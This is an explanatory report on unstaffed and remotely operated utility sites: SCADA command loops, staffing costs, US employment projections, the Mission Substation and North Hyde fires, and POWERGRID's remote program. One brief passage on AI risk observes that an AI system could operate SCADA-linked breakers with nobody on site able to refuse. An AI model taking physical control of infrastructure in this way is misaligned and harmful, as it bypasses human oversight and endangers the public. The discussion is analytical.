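# Unstaffed Substations, Remote-Run Plants and Merged Control Rooms: Where People Still Stand Between Automation and Infrastructure

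## How a site without staff is run

Electricity, water and pipeline companies deliver their product through thousands of sites, such as power stations, substations (where transformers change the voltage and switches connect one line to another), treatment works, pumping stations and valve stations. A staffed site has at least one operator present whenever it runs, while an unstaffed site normally runs with no operator, though guards, inspectors or repair crews may be there on a given day. Companies can leave a site unstaffed because of remote operation, in which operators in a control room watch one or more sites and send commands to the equipment over a communication link. Some companies then merge several control rooms into fewer, each responsible for more sites, which is called control-room consolidation.

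Operators run a site without staff mainly through two pieces of equipment. The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system is the computer system that shows them the state of distant equipment and sends out their commands. The remote terminal unit (RTU) is the device at the site that sends measurements to the control room and carries out those commands. Companies ran sites this way before the current worry about a shortage of skilled workers, and they also give other reasons for doing so, including cost, safety and better equipment.

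### From the screen to the breaker and back

Suppose a control-room operator wants to take a power line out of service. The line ends at a breaker, a switch that can interrupt current even during a fault. The operator selects the breaker's symbol on the screen and chooses "open". SCADA software checks that the operator has authority over the breaker and that nobody has tagged it, as operators do when a crew is working on the line. The software then sends a short digital message containing the RTU's address, the breaker's number and the action. The message travels over the site's communications link, which may be optical fibre, microwave, radio, a telephone line or a satellite.

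Many systems send a breaker command in two steps. The first message selects the breaker, and the RTU sends the selection back. SCADA sends a second message to execute the command only if the reply matches. This protects against a garbled message opening the wrong breaker, but not against a well-formed command from someone who isn't authorized to send it.

The RTU now closes a small electrical contact. Current from the site's battery flows through a coil in the breaker, the coil releases a latch, and a spring drives the main contacts apart. At a pipeline valve the RTU starts a motor instead, and a large valve can take minutes to close.

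The measurement comes back by a different path. A small auxiliary switch moves with the breaker's mechanism, and the RTU reads its position and reports "open". Separately, an instrument transformer scales the line current down from hundreds of amperes to a few, a device converts it to a number, and the RTU sends the number, typically every few seconds. On the screen, the breaker symbol changes and the current drops to zero. These two indications tell the operator that the breaker opened, though the operator can't see the breaker itself. If the auxiliary switch has jammed, the symbol will be wrong, and when the two indications disagree, somebody may have to drive to the site.

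PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, described the same loop in its 2009 rule on pipeline control rooms. It also said that some controllers (the pipeline industry's word for control-room operators) operate equipment through SCADA, while others send field staff to operate it. When drafting the rule, PHMSA proposed that companies check, point by point, that the field equipment matched the display. Pipeline companies objected that this would cost a great deal for little benefit.

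Controllers can be slow to respond even with good data. PHMSA's rule drew on a study by the National Transportation Safety Board. The Board began the study after several oil and fuel pipeline accidents in which SCADA showed signs of a leak some time before the controller started to respond.

### Actions that need no person

A short circuit can wreck a transformer before an operator, on site or off, has finished reading the alarm. A protection relay therefore detects the fault and trips the breaker by itself. It receives the same scaled-down current, compares it with a setting, and energises the breaker's coil directly. On a high-voltage line, the relay and breaker together usually clear a fault in about a tenth of a second. Many relays then reclose the breaker after a pause, because a lightning strike or a fallen branch often leaves no lasting damage.

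Pumps and turbines also have automatic protection. A pump stops when its inlet pressure falls too low, a turbine shuts down when it spins too fast, and a float switch turns off the pump before a tank overflows. These protections work without SCADA, the communication link or a person, and they work the same way at a staffed site. Removing the operator makes no difference in the first second of a fault, but it does in the minutes and hours afterwards, when someone has to find out what happened and decide whether it is safe to restart.

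People still choose the relay settings, but that job may also move off site. Idaho National Laboratory's *Virtualized Substations* (2026) describes a design in which relays run as software instead of as separate boxes. Engineers could then change a protection scheme much as they send out a software patch, with less need for technicians on site. The laboratory rates the technology's readiness at six on a nine-point scale, and several utilities are experimenting with it. Installation and maintenance would still require specialists. The design also depends on a secure network, so an insecure connection would put the settings of the site's fastest safeguard at risk.

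### What the person on site did

An on-site operator did four jobs: carrying out commands, noticing what instruments miss, refusing or overriding, and repairing. Remote operation replaces them very unevenly.

SCADA almost entirely replaces people in carrying out commands. O*NET's *Petroleum Pump System Operators, Refinery Operators, and Gaugers*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, still lists as a core task signalling other workers by telephone or radio to run pumps and to open and close valves. A SCADA command makes that call unnecessary. If the power, the controls or the link fails, the site needs manual operation, which means someone runs the equipment by hand, without SCADA. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*, people in that occupation must be able to do this when an outage or electrical fault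 upsets the plant.

Instruments can only partly replace a person's ability to notice problems, because they measure only what an engineer chose to measure. A person on a round may hear a worn bearing, smell gas, or see oil under a transformer. In a sponsored article for the trade magazine T&D World, Fabricio Silva of Systems with Intelligence, a company that sells remote monitoring, writes that heat scans, readings of breaker counters, and checks of switch positions still depend heavily on visits. He writes that utilities that monitor equipment continuously report 40 to 50 percent fewer trips to sites a year. Even by this vendor's figure, at least half the trips remain.

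Water treatment is even harder to monitor remotely. O*NET's *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators* ranks collecting and testing samples as the most important task, at 97 out of 100, ahead of adjusting the controls at 94. Meters can measure some properties of the water continuously, but a person has to collect the samples.

Remote operation mostly removes people's ability to refuse a command. At a staffed site, an operator who receives an instruction by telephone can ask the reason for it or refuse. The operator can also use a local override, a control at the site that lets a person there block or reverse a remote or automatic command. At a substation this is often a selector switch. Turning it to "local" blocks the RTU's commands, but the protection relays can still trip the breaker. Once the staff have gone, a control-room operator can still decline to send a command,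 but nobody at the site can refuse to carry it out. This may matter little for ordinary mistakes, since the control room often has a better view of the whole network. It matters more when an intruder or a faulty program sends a command that no control-room operator has considered.

Writers on AI risk also care about unstaffed sites. If an AI system needs people to act for it in the physical world, those people can refuse, but a breaker controlled over a SCADA link can be operated without anyone on site. How much on-site staff would restrain an AI system in practice is a separate question.

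People still do the repairs, but they now have to travel to the site. Operators in a control room can reset a device or restart a pump, but they cannot replace a burnt coil. Consistent with this continuing need for repair workers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of people who repair powerhouse, substation and relay equipment would stay about level between 2023 and 2033, rising from 25,400 to 25,700.

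How much people still notice problems and override the automation at an unstaffed site depends on how often someone visits. "Unstaffed" covers both a waterworks that an operator visits every morning and a valve station that nobody enters until something breaks.

| Job | Staffed site | Unstaffed site, visited daily | Unstaffed site, visited only for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out commands | Operator on site, or control room | Control room; by hand during a visit | Control room; by hand once a crew arrives |
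| Noticing what instruments miss | Within hours, on the next round | Within about a day | Possibly not until it causes a fault |
| Refusing or overriding on the spot | At once | Only during the visit | Only after a crew arrives |
| Repairing | Small repairs at once | During the visit, or after a call-out | After a call-out |

In the two right-hand columns the travel time of the nearest qualified person sets the limit on nearly everything except the commands themselves.

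### Why one post takes five people

A 24-hour post is one position filled day and night. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so the post needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people even if nobody is ever away.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees once absences are counted. A 40-hour week comes to 2,080 hours a year. Subtracting four weeks of holiday (160 hours), ten public holidays (80), five days of sickness (40) and five of training (40) leaves 1,760. A year has 8,760 hours, and 8,760 ÷ 1,760 is 4.98. The allowances are illustrative, but changing them does not alter the result much. Two weeks' holiday and no other absence gives 4.4 people, and a 36-hour week with eight weeks away gives 5.5. Longer shifts make no difference, since the hours to cover are the same. If safety rules require two people at a time, the number doubles.

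The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* puts median pay in those jobs at $105,080 a year in May 2025, so a 24-hour post, which takes five employees to fill, costs about $525,000 a year in wages before benefits. For water operators, whose median pay is $60,020, the same post costs about $300,000. A daily one-hour inspection with an hour's drive each way takes 1,095 hours a year, or about 0.6 of an employee. Replacing a 24-hour post with daily visits therefore removes more than four of the five jobs, and then visiting only when there is a fault saves comparatively little.

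Staffing every substation in a network was probably never realistic. The United States has over 55,000 substations, by Idaho National Laboratory's count. Keeping one person on duty at each of them around the clock would take about 275,000 people, more than six times the number who now operate all the country's power plants and dispatch its electricity. Even a company with plenty of applicants would have had a strong reason to run most of its substations remotely.

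### Who holds these jobs now

The latest official US projections, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics released on 27 August 2026, run from 2025 to 2035.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators, except nuclear | 29,800 | −5% |
| Nuclear reactor operators | 5,200 | −6% |
| Grid distributors and dispatchers | 8,600 | +1% |
| Water and wastewater operators | 131,000 | −6% |

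The Bureau expects the three electricity occupations to lose 1,700 jobs in total and water to lose 7,500, while total US employment grows by 3 percent. The only group expected to grow, by just 100 jobs, is the one that runs the grid from control rooms.

There is no separate count of pipeline workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data for Occupations Not Covered in Detail* gives 18,200 gas plant operators and 32,900 people in a category that combines petroleum pump operators with refinery staff. O*NET's *Browse by Industry*, which uses the older projections for 2023 to 2033, lists both groups as declining.

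Openings look plentiful by comparison, at about 3,400 a year in electricity and 10,000 in water, each close to 8 percent of current jobs. The Bureau expects all of them to come from workers retiring or changing occupation. An opening here is a projected need to hire rather than a vacant post, so these figures cannot show whether employers fail to fill their jobs.

The operators are not unusually old either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 23 percent of all US workers were 55 or over. In its 2025 household survey, the share was 11 percent among power operators and dispatchers (about 5,000 of 45,000) and 21 percent among water operators (25,000 of 118,000), whose median age was 41.6. It was also 21 percent in the nearest group for pipelines, which combines gas, petroleum and chemical plant operators.

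The electricity figure is weak evidence on its own. In the same Bureau of Labor Statistics survey a year earlier, 9,000 of 40,000 power operators, or 22 percent, were 55 or over. A workforce does not get that much younger in a year. The sample is small, and the 2025 average also lacks October because of the government shutdown. Silva's article cites a Canadian industry estimate that nearly half of utility workers, across all kinds of jobs, will reach retirement age within a decade. The closest US comparison is the share of operators who were 45 or over in 2025, which was 44 percent in water and 29 percent in electricity. The estimate is therefore plausible for water if retirement starts at 55.

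### Shortage or automation

Sites may be unstaffed because employers cannot find operators or because automation has removed the need for them. Better pay or more training places would bring staff back in the first case, but more applicants would make no difference in the second, because employers no longer want to fill the posts.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the expected decline in electricity and water jobs to automation. For electricity, it cites technological advances and greater efficiency, including modernised control rooms that automate some tasks, and adds that some forms of generation are shrinking. It expects fewer jobs even though it expects electricity use to rise. It says that rerouting power during an outage, a dispatcher's task, lends itself to automation. It also says that water plants may need fewer workers as automated systems manage more of the treatment.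 It does not cite a lack of recruits as a cause of either decline. *Automation, renewable energy policy impact energy employment*, a trade brief from 10/12 Industry Report, likewise attributes a 1 percent fall in US energy jobs from 2024 to 2025 largely to automation, renewable-energy policy and economics.

This is decent evidence about the cause of the projected decline but weaker evidence that no shortage exists, because a ten-year employment projection is a poor way to find unfilled posts. The forecast is also imprecise. In its previous edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of non-nuclear power plant operators would fall 11 percent, from 31,600 in 2024 to 28,000 in 2034, according to O*NET's *National Employment Trends*. It now projects a 5 percent fall, to 28,300 in 2035, mostly because it starts from a lower number. The Bureau assumes that technology will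 advance at its historical pace, but it calls the uncertainty about the effects of AI very high. If AI takes over control-room tasks faster than earlier software did, the declines would probably be steeper.

Both causes can operate at once. Power plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years of training and on-site experience to become fully competent, so a company can run short of experienced people while its headcount falls. Removing the staff from a site also leaves one fewer place to get that experience.

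## Unstaffed substations in the United States and Britain

Railway companies were among the first to take operators out of substations. Early electric railways ran on direct current, and substations along the track produced it with rotary converters, spinning machines that an attendant had to start, connect and watch. In December 1914 the Elgin and Belvidere Electric Company, which ran a rural line in Illinois, began running a substation without an attendant. When an approaching train caused the voltage in the overhead wire to fall, relays started the converter. They shut it down after the train had passed.

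The main reason was cost. The railway had been paying attendants to watch machines that idled between trains, and the idling wasted electricity too. The first installation came before the United States entered the First World War in 1917, so a wartime shortage of workers can't explain it. The war and the higher wages that followed probably sped up a change already under way.

These early substations followed fixed rules, and nobody could control them remotely. In the 1920s manufacturers added supervisory control, using relays and selectors borrowed from telephone exchanges. A dispatcher sent coded pulses down a pair of wires to operate one breaker among many, and a lamp showed whether it had moved. In 1927 Roy Wensley, a Westinghouse engineer, demonstrated Televox, a device that answered a telephone call to a substation and operated the switches in response to tones. British railways also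 adopted remote control, and in the early 1930s the Southern Railway ran the substations on its newly electrified Brighton line from a control room at Three Bridges. Computers reached utilities' control rooms in the 1960s, and the SCADA systems that followed let a few operators watch hundreds of sites.

Some substations in big cities kept their staff far longer. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company's (PG&E) Mission Substation in San Francisco opened in 1948 and has run unattended only since 1992. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E, gives both dates in its *Investigation Report on PG&E Mission Substation Fire and Outage* (2004).

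### Sites, control rooms and rules

The United States has over 55,000 substations, by the Idaho National Laboratory count given earlier. Britain's total depends on what counts as a substation. National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the high-voltage grid in England and Wales, has more than 300 large ones, and the local networks have hundreds of thousands of small ones, many of them just a transformer in a locked enclosure or on a pole. Neither country seems to publish a count of staffed substations. Probably almost none in either country always have an operator present, with a few exceptions such as some large stations that convert between alternating and direct current.

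There is no good national count of control rooms either, but PG&E is one utility that has consolidated its own. In 2003 operators in Daly City, just outside San Francisco, controlled Mission's local circuits, and others in San Mateo controlled its transmission breakers. PG&E later merged its local distribution control rooms into three. By December 2025 the operators handling Mission were in Concord, across the bay, and Vacaville, about 50 miles away, according to *How Experience and Skill Guided 1245 Members Through the SF Mission Substation* (2026), from the electrical workers' union IBEW 1245.

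No general rule in either country requires an operator at a substation. US reliability standards require certified operators in the control rooms that run the transmission grid, and British regulations require network owners to inspect their equipment. The companies largely decide how often anyone visits.

### Four fires at Mission Substation

Mission substation is a three-storey concrete building in the middle of San Francisco. Late on 26 November 1996, four years after it became unattended, a cable joint there short-circuited. SCADA reported the open breaker to the control room, but nobody went to look, because other cables still supplied the same customers. Smoke from the joint filled a switch cabinet and caused a second short circuit, which ignited the insulation on a bus, a set of metal bars that distributes power to many circuits.

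A PG&E employee on the night shift discovered the fire at about 1 a.m., when he stopped at the building to use the toilet. The company's insurance department concluded that an unattended substation needed either smoke detection or a quick response to tripped breakers, but PG&E adopted neither. In a 2005 order, the CPUC called the resulting conditions dangerous.

At 3:51 p.m. on Saturday 20 December 2003, a cable exploded and again set a bus on fire. The control-room operator was away from the desk, and the audible alarm stopped by itself after a few minutes. He learned of the fault ten minutes after it happened, when a customer-service representative called. Again no customer had lost power. The only available field worker was busy at Potrero Substation, so the operator asked him to check Mission when he finished. Managers received text messages about the fault but did not send anyone.

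At 5:24 p.m. the fire caused another short circuit, and 3,112 customers lost power. The field worker then left his task at Potrero and reached Mission at 5:42, where he saw smoke coming from the ventilation system. Luckily, he had stayed on after his shift ended. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that PG&E admitted its slow response may have prolonged the outage.

The control room then cut power to the whole building so that firefighters could enter safely. This blacked out about 100,000 customers. The firefighters cleared the smoke but found no fire, and PG&E restored power to about half the customers. At 9 p.m. workers found flames in the foreman's office. At 10:11 p.m., after a second shutdown had begun, firefighters found the main fire on the floor above. The last customers got their power back late the next evening.

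PG&E had removed the staff from Mission but left much of the building still set up for people working there. A transformer fault set off only a general alarm in the control room, so somebody had to read a panel beside the transformer to find out whether the oil was low or the windings were too hot. Each roof fan could be started only from a switch next to it, so firefighters had to climb up from a ladder truck to clear the smoke. The building had no smoke detectors. A floor plan hung in an envelope inside the door, but the fire commander didn't know about it.

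The control room, by contrast, had too much information. It received more than 1,800 alarms a day, and other windows usually hid most of the alarm list on the operators' screens. Operators could acknowledge every alarm at once with a single button, including alarms they had not read.

The CPUC made 26 findings. It recommended smoke detectors connected to SCADA, better alarm screens, written instructions for responding to a tripped breaker and a joint emergency plan with the fire department. It also told PG&E to have enough staff immediately available to investigate breaker alarms, but did not recommend putting an operator back in the building. PG&E paid $6.5 million instead of fines, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *State PUC Approves PG&E Outage Settlement Targeting Reliability and Safety Improvements* (2006).

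PG&E had already fitted smoke detectors and changed its response procedures when a breaker at Mission caught fire in March 2005. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that 23,461 customers lost power and that all had it back within about five hours. That was far better than in 2003, though the fault was of a different kind and may have been easier to handle.

The most recent fire was on 20 December 2025, exactly 22 years after the major 2003 fire. PG&E hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) covers the immediate cause. At 1:04 p.m. an arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge through the air, occurred in a cubicle holding a breaker. Relays cleared the fault within 60 milliseconds, but the cubicle had caught fire. About 14,000 customers lost power, and another 17,000 lost it for only seven seconds because automatic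 switching moved them to another transformer.

The deputy chief of the city's fire department told a hearing in February 2026 that the department did not receive a call for more than an hour, according to Local News Matters. PG&E took two hours to tell the city's emergency managers. Early accounts of the timing conflict. KQED's *Power Slowly Returning for Thousands of San Franciscans Still in the Dark* reported that the department received emergency calls from about 1 p.m., while SFist's *Power Restored for All But 20,000 PG&E Customers in SF* (2025) cited a fire lieutenant who put the start of the fire at about 2:15. The deputy chief's later testimony is probably more reliable, since the department had had weeks to check its records.

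Nobody from PG&E seems to have been in the building. Dave Montoya, the electrician who became the company's incident commander, was working at a substation in Millbrae, south of the city, when he got the call. He told his union that dead traffic lights and jams had complicated the drive. A blackout can therefore delay the people who come to fix it, and a company that plans around normal driving times will underestimate how long they take to arrive.

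When Montoya arrived, smoke was coming out the door and a third of the substation was off. He arranged with the control rooms to shut down the rest so firefighters could go in. This shutdown caused the outage to peak at about 4 p.m., according to KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*. More than 120,000 customers were then without power, and some waited three days to get it back.

Exponent concluded that an insulating board behind the breaker had most likely failed. The breaker's metal arms passed through holes in the board and touched the edges, and moisture and dirt probably helped current creep across its surface. Weeks before the failure, on 2 November, workers removed the previous breaker from the same cubicle, reported suspected water damage and photographed damage to the board. On 16 November they installed a spare breaker in front of the same board. PG&E inspected the substation on 5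 December. In May 2026 Exponent was still investigating the root cause, and its investigation should cover why nobody acted on what the workers had seen.

### The fire that closed Heathrow

North Hyde substation in west London supplies part of Heathrow Airport. *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's electricity supply, reconstructs the night of 20 March 2025 almost minute by minute. At 11:21 p.m. a short circuit destroyed a bushing, the insulated connector that carries high-voltage current into a transformer, and the transformer's oil caught fire. Relays disconnected the transformer in about 110 milliseconds. A standby transformer switched in automatically, and no customer lost power.

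The fire brigade received its first call at 11:22 and had an engine outside the fence at 11:28. Meanwhile, National Grid's control room was receiving alarms about the disconnected transformer. The company's standby engineer reached the site by 11:50, which suggests that nobody from National Grid was there when the fire began.

By then the supply had failed. The wind had carried heat and smoke towards a second transformer, which tripped at 11:49. The standby transformer, 30 metres away, was undamaged, but it shared a circuit with the second and lost its supply at the same moment. This cut off 71,655 customers, including part of Heathrow. The airport decided at 1:11 a.m. to close.

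At 12:34 a.m. on-site staff from SSEN Distribution, the company that runs the local network, judged that an indoor part of the substation was safe to switch back on but that an outdoor part, which was in the smoke, was not. About 42,000 customers had their power back by 12:47.

Firefighters could not tackle the fire itself until 5:36 a.m. They first needed written confirmation from a specially authorised engineer that the equipment was dead. Engineers had to isolate circuits at North Hyde and at another substation, Iver, and fit portable earths by hand. An earth connects a conductor to the ground, which protects workers if somebody re-energises the line by mistake. The work took four hours, which NESO considered reasonable in the conditions.

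In July 2018, nearly seven years before the fire, an oil sample from the bushing showed so much moisture that, under National Grid's own guidance, the bushing should have been replaced. Nobody acted on the recorded result. National Grid later scheduled basic maintenance on the transformer four times and postponed it each time, for reasons that included more urgent work elsewhere and the availability of resources. The transformer's water-spray fire system had been out of order since at least 2022.

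Prospect, a union that represents engineers, responded with *North Hyde report underlines urgency of ensuring resiliency of infrastructure* (2025), which also called for a resilient workforce. The postponed maintenance gives that argument some support, but NESO did not attribute the fire to a shortage of workers. NESO's 12 recommendations include following up on known defects, assessing the risk to a whole site, and planning for fires with the emergency services, but none calls for an operator on site. Ofgem (2025), Britain's energy regulator, opened an enforcement investigation into National Grid on 2 July, the day NESO's findings became public.

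### Whether a resident operator would have helped

| Time from the first fault | Mission, 2003 | Mission, 2025 | North Hyde, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company worker on site | 1 h 51 min | Unclear | Within 29 min |
| Fire service called | 2 h 7 min | Over 1 h | 1 min |
| Whole substation off | 2 h 6 min, deliberately | About 3 h, deliberately | 28 min, automatically |
| Firefighters reach the main fire | 6 h 20 min | Between about 3 and 5 h | 6 h 15 min |

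A resident operator would probably have made the most difference in 2003. Anyone in the building would have noticed the cable explode, an hour and a half before the first customers lost power. The CPUC believed that PG&E would have avoided the blackout if it had carried out the 1996 recommendations. That is not quite evidence for resident staff, because one of those recommendations was to seal the openings that let smoke into the switch cabinets.

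A prompt visit would have achieved nearly as much. The field worker took 18 minutes to get from Potrero to Mission. If the control room had sent him as soon as it learned of the fault, he would have arrived at about 4:20 p.m., an hour before anybody lost power. The CPUC thought that somebody would have gone immediately on a normal weekday. That Saturday, there was no spare worker within reach and no instruction to send one.

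In 2025 an operator at Mission could have called the fire department within minutes. The firefighters would still have needed the power off, so the large blackout would probably have started earlier, though it might have been shorter if the fire had done less damage. An operator might also have helped before the fire. Exponent found that four ventilation fans didn't work, that water had ruined the air filters, and that rain collected in the basement. Someone on daily rounds would almost certainly have noticed these problems, although Exponent could not tell how much they contributed to the fire. Daily rounds would probably not have helped with the damaged board, because it sat behind the breaker and the workers who did see it had already reported a problem.

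The case for a resident operator is weakest at North Hyde. The moisture in the bushing wasn't visible from outside, one person could not have put out a burning transformer, and somebody called the fire brigade within a minute anyway. An operator could have warned the control room that the fire was blowing towards the second transformer, but NESO concluded that heat, smoke and the firefighting would have forced a shutdown in any case. An operator with the right authorisation could perhaps have started making the site safe sooner, but travel time was not the main delay, because the standby engineer arrived by 11:50 p.m. and switching didn't begin until 1:35 a.m.

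An operator today could also do less in a fire than one could in 1996, when the employee who found the fire went back into the burning building and up to the second floor. PG&E barred its staff from smoke-filled substations in 2003, after an incident at Potrero. Montoya recalled that electricians used to put on respirators and go in, but no longer do. A resident operator's job would now be to get out, raise the alarm and advise the firefighters from outside. That advice has some value, since in 2003 the fire department didn't know who was in charge for PG&E until about four hours after the first alarm. In 2025 it had only paper maps of the substation, according to ABC7 News' *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability* (2026).

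The same fires are a reason to keep people out. The arc flash in 2025 threw open the cubicle door, and anybody standing in front of it could have died. At North Hyde the bushing flung pieces of porcelain hard enough to damage the next transformer. Staffing a site around the clock puts people near such equipment for far more time than monthly visits do, and for most of that time they would not prevent anything.

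Remote and automatic switching is also faster than switching by hand. Automatic equipment limited the interruption for 17,000 San Francisco customers to seven seconds, and at North Hyde it replaced the first failed transformer without any interruption. Heathrow had two other supply points, but changing over to them required manual switching, which the airport expected to take 10 to 12 hours. NESO suggested that such sites consider automatic or remote switching, which would reduce their reliance on people at the equipment.

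A company could afford to staff a site as important as Mission. At the wages given earlier, a 24-hour post would cost about $525,000 a year before benefits, or roughly $5 for each of the 100,000 customers who depend on the substation. At a substation serving 2,000 customers, the same post would cost over $260 per customer. A company could get much of the benefit for less by keeping a qualified person on call within 20 minutes of several large substations, and by requiring the control room to send that person whenever a breaker trips without explanation. These fires are not a test of an operator's power to refuse a command, which matters more in deliberate attacks such as those on the Ukrainian and Polish grids.

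## Remote operation of India's transmission substations

Power Grid Corporation of India (POWERGRID) cites a shortage of experienced workers as a reason for unstaffed substations, a reason missing from the American and British cases. The company is 51 percent state-owned and runs one of the world's largest transmission networks. *National Transmission Asset Management Centre (NTAMC)*, an early POWERGRID plan for the program, lists "lack of experienced manpower" among the company's challenges, along with competitive bidding for new projects and a demanding regulator. Because communication systems had become cheaper, POWERGRID proposed to manage its substations remotely with the skilled people it already had. It aimed to have only security personnel on site.

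### Shortage and cost

R. N. Nayak, then the company's chairman, gave a different reason for the program. According to Infrastructure Today, he called having eight people at each substation a waste of manpower and expected a national centre to control every substation by 2013.

The network was also growing quickly, from 100 substations in 2005 to 192 in 2012, according to T&D India's *PGCIL takes tally of remotely managed substations to 238* (2020), which says that monitoring them all on site would not have been economic. At eight people each, the 92 new substations would have needed 736 more workers in seven years. A company can recruit that many people in that time, but it can't easily give them all long experience.

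The two explanations are compatible, because if experienced operators are scarce, it is wasteful to have eight of them watching equipment that mostly runs by itself. The explanations imply different staffing if skilled workers became plentiful, and Nayak's remark suggests that POWERGRID would still not have wanted eight operators at every site. The shortage probably affected the timing of the program more than its outcome.

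A later account of the shortage is about different workers. In 2021 India's power ministry set up the Task Force on Modernization of Transmission under POWERGRID's chairman. Its *Report on Modernization of Transmission System and making Smart & Future Ready* (2023) describes, in a section on inadequate skilled labour, a loss of experts in building lines and in testing and commissioning new technology. The section also says India has too few specialists to maintain newer equipment, such as gas-insulated switchgear and direct-current links, so utilities depend on the manufacturers and repairs take longer. It doesn't mention a shortage of people to staff substations. Taking operators off site would do little for this shortage of specialists unless POWERGRID retrained them to fill it.

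The task force rated remote operation of substations "essential" and called it cost-effective, but it did not assess the costs or benefits of any of its recommendations. POWERGRID has a commercial interest in remote operation because it sells consultancy to state utilities that want to set up similar control centres.

### Who switches and who repairs

The program has a national centre at Manesar (near Delhi), a backup national centre, regional centres and maintenance hubs. In the original plan, operators at Manesar would run the substations. The regional centres would coordinate maintenance and take over operation if Manesar failed. Each hub would send crews to three or four nearby substations.

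POWERGRID has since swapped the first two roles. According to POWERGRID's *NTAMC*, the regional centres now control the substations, and Manesar monitors the whole network and takes over from a regional centre in an emergency. Manesar also houses the cybersecurity centre and manages the databases for the protection relays. The backup centre can do all of Manesar's work after a disaster. The company doesn't explain the swap, but a regional operator has far fewer substations to know. With the 11 regional centres that existed in March 2020, each would control about 27 of today's substations.

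The regional operators also work with load despatch centres, the control rooms that balance supply and demand across the grid. A separate company now runs these centres, so a planned switching operation usually still involves two people in different organisations. Either can question it, though both work away from the substation.

Commands travel mainly over a fast optical fibre network that POWERGRID owns and controls. Much of the fibre runs inside the wire along the top of the company's transmission towers, so a cyclone that brings down towers can cut the power line and the communication link together. This is one reason the plan called for redundant links.

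Cameras replace some of what an operator on site would notice. Mukul's article *An 'Isro' of power transmission has come up, quietly* describes a visit to Manesar in March 2015, when the company was installing about seven cameras per substation, which would come to more than 1,300 across the 192 substations it then had. The centre had 57 staff, or about 11 on duty at a time if they were spread evenly over the day. They could not have watched every picture, so the cameras were probably most useful for checking a site after an alarm. Mukul also reported that the team had averted a blackout when heavy snow threatened a substation, but did not explain how.

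If the communication link fails or a breaker doesn't respond, somebody from a hub has to drive to the site. POWERGRID doesn't seem to publish how long this takes, but the 84 hubs that Mukul counted allow a rough estimate. If India's 3.3 million square kilometres were divided equally among them, each hub would cover an area slightly smaller than Switzerland. The average straight-line distance from the centre of a round area that size is about 75 km, so the drive would take one and a half to two hours on ordinary roads. Many journeys would be shorter because substations cluster near cities and power stations, but a crew in the Himalayas in winter could need much longer. By comparison, National Grid's standby engineer reached North Hyde within half an hour.

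The security guards who remain on site are useful because they can raise an alarm. At Mission Substation in 2003, a guard with a telephone could have done so well before any customer lost power. But guards generally have no authority or training to operate high-voltage equipment, so they can't replace an operator who could refuse a command or switch by hand.

### From 192 staffed sites to ten control rooms

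The program took longer than Nayak expected. By the time Mukul visited, two years after the target date, the company had connected 70 of its 192 substations and finished checking 45. The checks were laborious because an average substation had 4,000 signals, and engineers had to confirm that each one belonged to the right piece of equipment.

The company had begun connecting substations only in January 2015, so this was a fast start. The pace later slowed, to 38 substations in the year to March 2019 and 24 in the following year. By March 2021, POWERGRID managed 242 of its 259 substations remotely, according to T&D India's *Over 90 per cent of PGCIL's substations remotely managed* (2021). It managed 285 remotely in March 2025 and 296 in August 2026. The company had 291 substations in total in March 2026, according to POWERGRID's *Power Grid Corporation of India Ltd Directors Report* (2026),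 so it has either opened more since or counts them differently in the two figures. Either way, it can now run practically all of them remotely.

The 2015 figures allow a before-and-after comparison, but only with several assumptions. It assumes that Nayak's eight people were all shift operators, that a 24-hour post takes five employees, and that each of the nine regional centres of the time had three such posts. It also assumes that the 57 people at Manesar were its whole staff and that the company carried out its plan in full.

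| 192 substations, as in 2015 | Operators at every substation | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|
| Places with an operator on duty day and night | 192 | 10 |
| Operators employed | 1,536 | 192 (57 at Manesar, 135 in the regions) |
| Operators on duty at any moment | About 307 | About 38 |
| Maintenance hubs | None | 84 |

On these assumptions, POWERGRID would need 1,344 fewer operators. Hiring eight new workers for each hub would halve that reduction, and hiring 16 would eliminate it. But the hubs probably took over many maintenance workers the company already employed, in which case most of the reduction would remain.

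The figure of three posts at each regional centre is a guess, but even with six, the company would still need about 1,200 fewer operators. The figure of eight people per substation matters much more. If it included maintenance staff, there were fewer operators to remove.

Mukul put the cost of the Manesar centre at around 1.7 billion rupees, then about $27 million. That is roughly $20,000 for each operator no longer needed, excluding new equipment at the substations. POWERGRID would pay this once but save the wages every year, so the savings could have justified the program even without a shortage.

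How much the number of staffed places falls depends on what counts as staffed. The number of places where an operator can send a command at 3 a.m. falls from 192 to ten. Adding the hubs gives 94 places with skilled workers, but the hub crews may work only in the daytime. If guards stay at every substation, the number of sites with a person present doesn't fall. The first two counts matter more for who stands between an automated system and the equipment, because a guard can call for help but normally can't work the breakers.

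### Have the operators left?

The main weakness of the POWERGRID figures is that they count remotely controlled substations, which may still have operators on site. In The Hindu's *Tangedco looks at remote maintenance of sub-stations*, an official at Tangedco, Tamil Nadu's state electricity company, said that it still posted people to its new automated substations and thought they would be more useful elsewhere. Even a small substation needed at least two technical workers on each of three shifts. Filling those two posts around the clock takes about ten employees, at a much smaller site than most of POWERGRID's.

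POWERGRID doesn't seem to publish the number of people at each substation. The task force asked utilities for typical staffing at each size of substation, but its chapter of survey results has no section on staffing.

Company-wide totals don't settle the matter either, because they don't separate guards, cleaners, builders and technicians. POWERGRID's *Integrated Annual Report (FY 24-25)* (2025) lists 7,406 permanent employees, 1,642 permanent workers and 19,219 non-permanent workers. Eight people at each of today's 296 substations would total 2,368, more than a quarter of the permanent staff. It seems unlikely that the company still staffs its substations with so many of them. But non-permanent workers outnumber permanent staff by two to one, and some may do jobs at substations that permanent operators used to do.

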